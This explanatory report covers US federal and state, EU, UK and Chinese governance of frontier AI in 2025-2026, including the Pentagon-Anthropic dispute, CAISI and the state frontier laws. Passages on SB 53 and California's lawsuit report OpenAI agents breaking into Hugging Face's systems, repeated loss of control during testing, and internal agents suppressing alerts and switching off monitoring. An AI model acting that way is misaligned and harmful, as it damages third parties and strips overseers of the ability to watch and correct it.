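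A restriction based on nationality suggests export-control law, which the Commerce Department administers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. Congress designed these powers to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. They do not address whether a model is safe for Americans, but Americans can also lose access to a restricted model if the company cannot tell which users are foreign nationals.

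The June order did not prevent any of this. Its clause on licensing means only that the section on frontier models creates no power to require licenses. Another clause preserves the authority that federal departments already have by law. Trump could therefore disclaim compulsory licensing on June 2 and still keep the export powers that the government apparently used on June 12.

### Why did the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic?

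The Pentagon's power comes mainly from its budget. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks, under terms that ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put the right to "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic would support almost everything the armed forces wanted but would not drop those two limits. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. It also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally bought data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that surveillance law had not anticipated this.

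The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either thing, and that existing law and its own policies already covered both. Its main objection was that an elected government answers to voters for how it uses force, and that officers should not have to ask a software company's permission during an operation. This is a serious argument, and it would also apply to a company with worse judgement than Anthropic's. But a supplier is normally free to decide what it will sell and on what terms, and a customer who dislikes those terms can buy from someone else.

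Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to accept and threatened two contradictory measures if he refused. One was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders, to compel Anthropic to supply the model on Hegseth's terms. The other was to declare the company a supply-chain risk, too dangerous to supply the model at all.

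Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which it said contained protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

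The formal designation in early March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic read it as allowing an aircraft manufacturer to keep using Claude for payroll but not in its work for the Pentagon. But a cautious manufacturer might decide it was simpler to stop using Claude altogether. Anthropic told the courts that it stood to lose far more revenue than the contract was worth.

The government had relied on two procurement statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The results differed:

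- In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 against Trump's instruction to agencies and the designation under one of the statutes. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".
- In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other statute while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during an armed conflict. They set an expedited hearing for May.

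Together, the rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Both were provisional, and neither finally settled whether the government may use a law against sabotage to punish an American supplier over contract terms. Lin's reasoning is hard to rebut, because a company that publicly refuses a customer's terms is behaving quite differently from one that secretly tampers with its product.

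In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive about AI in national security. Anthropic was not among them. Its relations with the rest of the government were better by September, when it signed the Joint Commitment alongside its rivals.

The dispute was about a company's limits on the use of a model, not about whether the model was safe to release. It still affects safety decisions, because other developers saw what can happen to a company that refuses the government. When an official next asks for early access or objects to a name on a list of partners, a company with large federal contracts will remember this dispute, even if nobody mentions it. Such pressure could make a model safer or less safe. In this case the government used it against a restriction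 that the developer considered a safeguard.

### What has Congress enacted?

Congress has not passed a law that requires federal testing of frontier models or lets an official block a release on general safety grounds. Officials mainly use statutes written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and the export and procurement laws were aimed mainly at foreign adversaries. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 deals with AI directly, but it mostly supports research and voluntary standards. It required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

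This leaves courts to decide how far the older laws reach. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the government has a fairly strong case for requiring a company to fill its order for an existing product first. It would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to do things the company had deliberately taught it not to do, because that would mean ordering a different product. No court tested Hegseth's threat to use the Act, because he chose the blacklist instead.

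The White House sent Congress its own legislative framework in March 2026. In early June, members of both parties released a discussion draft that would create a federal system for governing AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Discussion drafts are released for comment, several steps before a vote, and this one had not become law by early December.

Congress can influence CAISI without passing a new regulatory law. It sets the centre's budget, can demand the unpublished reports, and could establish the centre by statute with a Senate-confirmed director. The director might still be dismissed within a week of confirmation, but senators would have had a chance to ask how he or she would handle a bad result.

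## What happens to federal safety roles when the presidency changes hands?

The main federal order on AI safety and the terms of the company heads who advised the Department of Homeland Security on AI both ended on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden. The government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place, and the office that ran them continued under a new name with a different mission. Less than seventeen months after taking office, Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit models to the government before release.

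### The 2023 order and its reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies, but one provision used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, to make developers report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful models. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to disclose their current and planned training runs, how they protected the models' weights, who held those weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests.

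A developer whose model did badly in those tests had to tell Commerce but could still release the model. Commerce began collecting information in early 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

Trump revoked the order within hours of his inauguration, in a document that cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. On January 23 he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The official reason was that Biden's policies were barriers to American innovation. The White House was still calling them "overreaching and harmful" in June 2026.

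The revocation ended the reporting duty but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could restore the duty without asking Congress. California's legislature also used part of the definition, the figure of 10²⁶ operations, in Senate Bill 53, a state statute that no president can revoke.

### The Homeland Security advisory board

Biden's order also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary, announced its 22 members in April 2024. They included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, as well as civil rights advocates, academics and elected officials. The board advised on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It helped produce voluntary recommendations that November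 but had no authority over model releases.

The board lasted less than nine months. On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, citing misuse of resources and a need to focus on national security. He did not single out AI, and in the same memo he dismissed the members of a board investigating a major Chinese hacking campaign.

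The company heads soon regained their access to government. Amodei, Pichai and Huang were among the executives who met Trump over lunch on September 29, 2026, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). But a lunch is a poor substitute for a standing board with a public membership list. The board had also included people from outside the industry, whereas Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) described the lunch guests as nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders.

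### Why the testing agreements survived

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, in August 2024. The institute soon used the access these gave it to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart, which was the two governments' first joint evaluation, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

No law required the companies or the government to continue the testing agreements after January 2025, but both had reasons to. The companies got free testing from specialists who could consult the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. The new administration got an early look at models that might matter to national security, at little cost and without regulating anyone. The parties later renegotiated the agreements, and three more developers joined in May 2026.

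More companies joined the voluntary commitments of July 2023 over the following year, and Trump never formally cancelled them. In March 2025, Anthropic removed a page about them from its website. After press coverage, the company said it still stood by the commitments.

The commitments may still exist, but the administration that negotiated them has left office, and its successor has shown little interest in whether companies keep them. In September 2026, the new administration negotiated its own pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with several of the same companies.

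### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. She left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, and later joined Anthropic. Also in February 2025, Reuters reported that the American delegation to an international AI summit in Paris would not include the institute's staff. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

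On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He did not say which standards he meant. The institute worked through guidelines and voluntary agreements and had never had the power to limit anyone, so his explanation fits Biden's wider policy better than it fits the institute.

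The new mission kept a good deal of the old work. CAISI would still make agreements with developers, test their models and help write voluntary standards, and it would stay within NIST. The Commerce Department changed the emphasis in three ways:

- Testing would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as the examples.
- CAISI would assess foreign models too, and look for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in those from adversaries.
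- It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, but it is much harder to demonstrate beforehand that a model will escape its developer's control. Such a risk can look speculative until there is an incident like the one in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

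Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. Paulo Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

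The record so far supports MacKenzie on testing and Carvao on priorities. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation which found that agents built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. This was proper safety testing, but it also served the competition with China. By March 2026, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed the adoption of American AI at home and abroad as CAISI's first two areas of focus. Tracking competition with China came next, followed by deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

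Commerce did not announce dismissals when it renamed the institute, but in the same month the institute's parent agency, NIST (2025), announced acting heads for six posts, including chief financial officer and chief counsel. The centre's annual budget in November 2026 was still the $10 million it had started with in 2024, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

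### A change of direction within one presidency

Policy can change almost as much without an election as with one, as it did in Trump's first eighteen months back in office. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to remove regulations that slowed AI down and gave CAISI the job of testing frontier models for national security risks. In December he signed an order against state AI laws. By the following May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), his staff were drafting an order that would have given the government 90 days with advanced models before their release. The version he signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days.

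The executive order on AI that the White House issued doesn't present itself as a break with the administration's earlier stance, although Claire Cameron (2026) headlined her article about it *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. In the order, Trump credits himself with removing his predecessor's "bureaucratic constraints" and then acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Most of the order is about defending computer networks, and the earliest deadlines listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* are for protecting the government's own networks.

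The most likely cause of the shift is that models had become much better at hacking. In April, Anthropic had limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations for that reason. The National Security Agency was reportedly using it even though the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called parts of the June order "a rehash" of Biden's. In a statement quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*, he said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He had a point, but the two schemes differ. Biden's order required developers to send reports and covered several kinds of danger, while Trump's lets them volunteer the model itself and covers only cyberattacks. Testers with access to the model can find things that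 the developer missed or left out of a report, but only if the developer takes part. In this respect the June order is closer to the institute's 2024 agreements, which Trump had never dismantled, than to Biden's reporting duty.

CAISI's leadership changed during the same months. Commerce replaced Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quoted an official who said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was at its height, so Burns's last job, at Anthropic, may have counted against him, but Commerce did not say so.

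When Fall resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). The April announcement had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit, so the official's explanation is hard to accept without more evidence.

Arvind Raman, who was still the acting director in early November, is formally more secure. The Senate confirmed him as director of NIST on May 18, and he was sworn in on June 30, according to the American standards body ANSI (2026).

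Throughout these changes, the administration preferred cooperation to compulsion. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance was still making that case on September 29. Trump has since asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks, which could change the policy again.

### How long each instrument lasts

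How easily an instrument can be ended depends mostly on how many people have to agree. A president can revoke an order alone, and a department can dismiss its advisers with a memo. Either party to an agreement can abandon it. Repealing a statute requires a vote of Congress and either the president's signature or a veto override.

| Instrument | Began | What happened after January 20, 2025 | Who could end it |
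|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty | October 2023 | Ended that day | The president |
| Homeland Security AI board | April 2024 | Members dismissed that day | The department |
| Director of the AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Left within weeks | The department, or the director by resigning |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Kept its old name and mission until June 2025 | The department |
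| Testing agreements | August 2024 | Renegotiated; more companies joined in 2026 | Either side |
| Voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Never formally cancelled, but without active oversight | Each company, for itself |
| National AI Initiative Act | January 2021 | Still in force | Congress |

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is the best evidence that statutes survive a change of president. Congress passed it as part of an annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. The Act has since outlasted Trump's first term and Biden's presidency. Biden's revoked order appears as a note to the Act in the legal site CounselStack's copy of the US Code.

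But a statute protects only what Congress wrote into it. The Act required NIST to produce a risk management framework but left most of its contents to whoever was in office. NIST published it in 2023, and Trump's Action Plan later directed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Executive orders can also last longer than the general pattern suggests if the next president supports them. Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies remained in force under Biden. Biden's order on AI data centres, signed six days before he left office, remained in force until July 2025, when Trump replaced it with one that also opened federal land to data centres, as the text on the legal reference site CustomsMobile shows. The policy continued because both presidents wanted data centres.

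The evidence on career staff is weaker. Civil servants are harder to dismiss than political appointees, and the continued testing suggests that enough of them stayed to carry it out. But the institute was fourteen months old at the inauguration, and many of its staff were recent recruits, who have less protection than established civil servants. ABC News reported further departures in 2026. Specialists with legal protection can still resign, and the companies pay much better.

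### Should a new president be able to undo so much?

There is a strong democratic argument that a new president should be able to change federal AI safety policy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", and Trump did so on his first day. Voters who wanted a lighter approach to AI got what they voted for. Biden had imposed the reporting duty without a new vote in Congress, under a law that critics thought he was stretching, so he had little reason to expect his successor to keep it. Mistakes would also persist if no election could change the policy. For example, the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to get more ability from less computing power.

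The main harm from turnover is lost expertise. Testing a frontier model well takes practice, because testers have to learn how to bring out abilities that its developer may not have noticed. They also need the trust of the company's engineers and of the agencies that hold classified information. A new director can read the files in a week but will take much longer to build those relationships. Elections cause only part of this loss. CAISI went through three directors, Burns, Fall and Raman, in four months under one president.

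Companies can also wait out a rule they dislike. When Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, the election was two months away and one candidate's party had promised to repeal the executive order behind the proposal. A developer that needed a year to build a reporting system could reasonably have delayed the work. There is no good evidence that any frontier developer did this deliberately, but the incentive was obvious and grows near the end of every presidential term. Conversely, a company that relies on a lenient president may have to add safeguards in a hurry under the next one.

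The democratic argument is much stronger for the policy than for the government's ability to test models. Voters can reasonably decide whether companies must submit their models, and change their minds four years later. Whatever they decide, the government will need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Trump's administration began by playing down the institute's work, but in 2026 it needed the ability to test models. It would have been better prepared if the centre had kept a permanent director and a settled mission.

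Congress could protect a federal AI safety body by writing it into law. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have done this for the AI Safety Institute, passed a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further. On June 16, the House Science Committee (2026) produced a draft that would amend the National AI Initiative Act to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days of enactment. A later Commerce Secretary could still change the centre's priorities but could not abolish it by announcement.

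### What the November 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. The election did not alter any executive order or remove any administration official. Its effects begin in January 2027, when the new Congress takes office.

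The biggest immediate change will be in Congress's power to inspect. Democrats will chair the committees and control their subpoenas (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). They could demand CAISI's unpublished reports or the secret testing framework the White House completed in August. The administration might resist, particularly over classified material, and a court fight could take months. Even so, officials who tone down a finding will have to consider that a hostile committee may later read both versions.

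The Senate will also be able to block nominees for Commerce Secretary and for the heads of NIST and the National Security Agency, if any of those posts falls vacant. This power does not directly affect CAISI, because Commerce appoints its director without a Senate vote.

New laws will be harder to enact because Trump keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). Still, incoming Democrats were preparing AI bills by November 7, according to Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought strong legislation now looked much more likely, although he did not think AI had decided people's votes.

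On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted.

With those numbers, bills that some Republicans already support have a better chance of passing. A permanent testing centre may be one of them, since the June draft came from a Republican-controlled committee. Compulsory approval of new models is much less likely to become law while Trump is president. Presidents are reluctant to veto military funding, so Democrats could try to attach a smaller measure to the annual defence bill, as Congress did with the 2020 Act. They could also try to raise CAISI's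 budget in a spending bill that Trump had other reasons to sign.

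## Which decisions have US states, the EU, the UK and China taken up?

China is the only one of these governments that approves AI models before the public can use them. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but developers do not need its permission to release one. California and New York mainly regulate what developers publish and report, and neither state's AI law lets an official block a release. The UK tests models by agreement with the companies.

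| Jurisdiction | What a developer must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect some whistleblowers | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Not under the AI law, though a court might under older laws |
| New York (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a framework, file disclosures, report incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
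| European Union | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | Nobody | None | No |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register before a public launch | Cyberspace Administration | Fines under other laws, suspension of the service | Yes, before launch |

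### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 leaves safety decisions with developers but requires large developers to publish how they make those decisions and to follow what they publish. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and of outside evaluators' role in them, by the day they release a new frontier model. The summary can appear in a system card, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the kind of redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

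The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as the documents the law requires.

Reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals mostly with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The office must review every report from a developer and can pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it cannot order the developer to do anything under the statute. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary each year. There are so few frontier developers that officials will have to leave out anything that identifies one, so the summary may not tell the public much.

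Late changes to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

Winshell (2025) criticised these amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* for narrowing who qualifies. The protections cover only employees who work on the most serious risks, so an engineer who repairs a crashed server and suspects that an AI agent caused the crash might not qualify. Yet OpenAI had exactly this kind of warning before its models broke into Hugging Face.

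### Did the law cover the Hugging Face incident?

The intrusion was probably not reportable. The intruders reached five customer datasets, which is far less harm than most reportable incidents involve. The category for models that deceive their developers may not apply either, because a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks it was a mistake to leave such incidents out (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, Senate Bill 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then, stricter reporting would have added little to OpenAI's burden, since it had already had to explain its own incident in public, and its competitors would have to meet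 the same standard.

A later discovery comes closer to the statutory definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If they did so deceptively and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell the state. Such reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

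### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face incident. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta already had a say in the company's structure through the 2025 restructuring agreement, but this case is about how OpenAI tests its models.

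According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July.

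The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under Senate Bill 53. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers a company misled, so the total could be much higher.

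The court orders Bonta wants could matter more than the money. He has asked a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them and remove the danger to the public. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty clause of Senate Bill 53, provides only for fines. If Bonta wins, a law against misleading customers would give him more control over how OpenAI tests its models than California's AI statute does.

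Four days earlier, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups had sued five leading AI companies to halt development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). These groups cannot sue for penalties under Senate Bill 53. They also face a harder task than Bonta, because a judge is probably more willing to order better safeguards at one company than to halt development at five.

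### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed substantially after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, follows California's disclosure approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

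The prohibition would have been difficult to apply, because developers would have had to predict what a court would later consider an unreasonable risk. Cautious developers might have held back useful models. But the prohibition was the only part of the bill that dealt directly with the decision to release a model.

Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties in New York's RAISE Act. The heavier tier applies to large developers, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, compared with 15 days in California. The amended law omits the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, and its fines are lower, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

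New York's main advantage over California is that a regulator can add to the rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the Act. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience of demanding records from reluctant companies. Most changes in California require legislation, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

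Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which finds that all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that California's choices about how to apply its law will affect policy elsewhere.

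### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override (pre-empt) state AI laws by passing a federal law, but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an order on December 11, 2025, that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it. But an executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the department would have to persuade a court. It would struggle to argue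 that the state laws conflict with federal law on frontier safety, because Congress has enacted so little. It might instead argue that they burden interstate commerce too heavily. The department is not publicly known to have sued over either state's frontier law.

Several proposals in Congress went further than the order could:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares its rules for frontier models with those of the states.
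- On July 23 the two introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members. Its full title promises independent evaluation and reporting. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before House committees.
- Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident.
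- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

The Homeland Security bill and the Senate draft would give federal officials a power none of them has now. The Senate draft would also take power from the states, and people who want stronger regulation disagree about whether the exchange is worthwhile. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its pre-emption.

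Companies reasonably object to different rules in fifty states, and a model released in one state is in practice available in all of them. But nobody writing Senate Bill 53 in 2025 foresaw that the first major incident would be a break-in during a test. California can correct the bill's definition in the next legislative session. If Congress had taken over the subject, only Congress could make that correction, and it is usually slower.

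All these bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. California's Senate Bill 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates California law.

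### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission can also classify a model this way for other reasons. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. It must test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards, and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

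The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and companies have responded differently. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show this another way.

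Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the Commission, normally by the time they release the model. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The Hugging Face incident looks closer to the five-day category than to anything in California's definition, though the Act may not cover research models that have never been on the European market.

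The AI Office also has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. This gives outsiders a formal way to start an inquiry, which METR and the other embedded assessors in the United States lack. But the Commission decides how to respond.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

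The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 proposed postponing the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, but left the August 2026 date for frontier models alone. The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a frontier developer or withdrawn a model under the new powers. Those powers were only four months old in December 2026, and an investigation that leads to a fine could easily take longer.

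### How these laws reach inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, divides legal responsibility between two OpenAI companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most powerful models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code of Practice. Its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes".

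Those directors could matter because their company is the one that offers the models in Europe. In principle they could refuse to launch a model there, but the framework gives them oversight and does not mention a veto. A parent company can also normally replace its subsidiary's directors. If the Irish board objected to a model that Sam Altman wanted to release, it would probably need the Commission's support to hold out for long.

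The framework lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary, which gives lawyers a much larger role than they have under the Preparedness Framework. The Irish board and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee both see material changes, but OpenAI does not specify who gives final approval. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it has not followed the EU code, it must draw up a plan to fix this.

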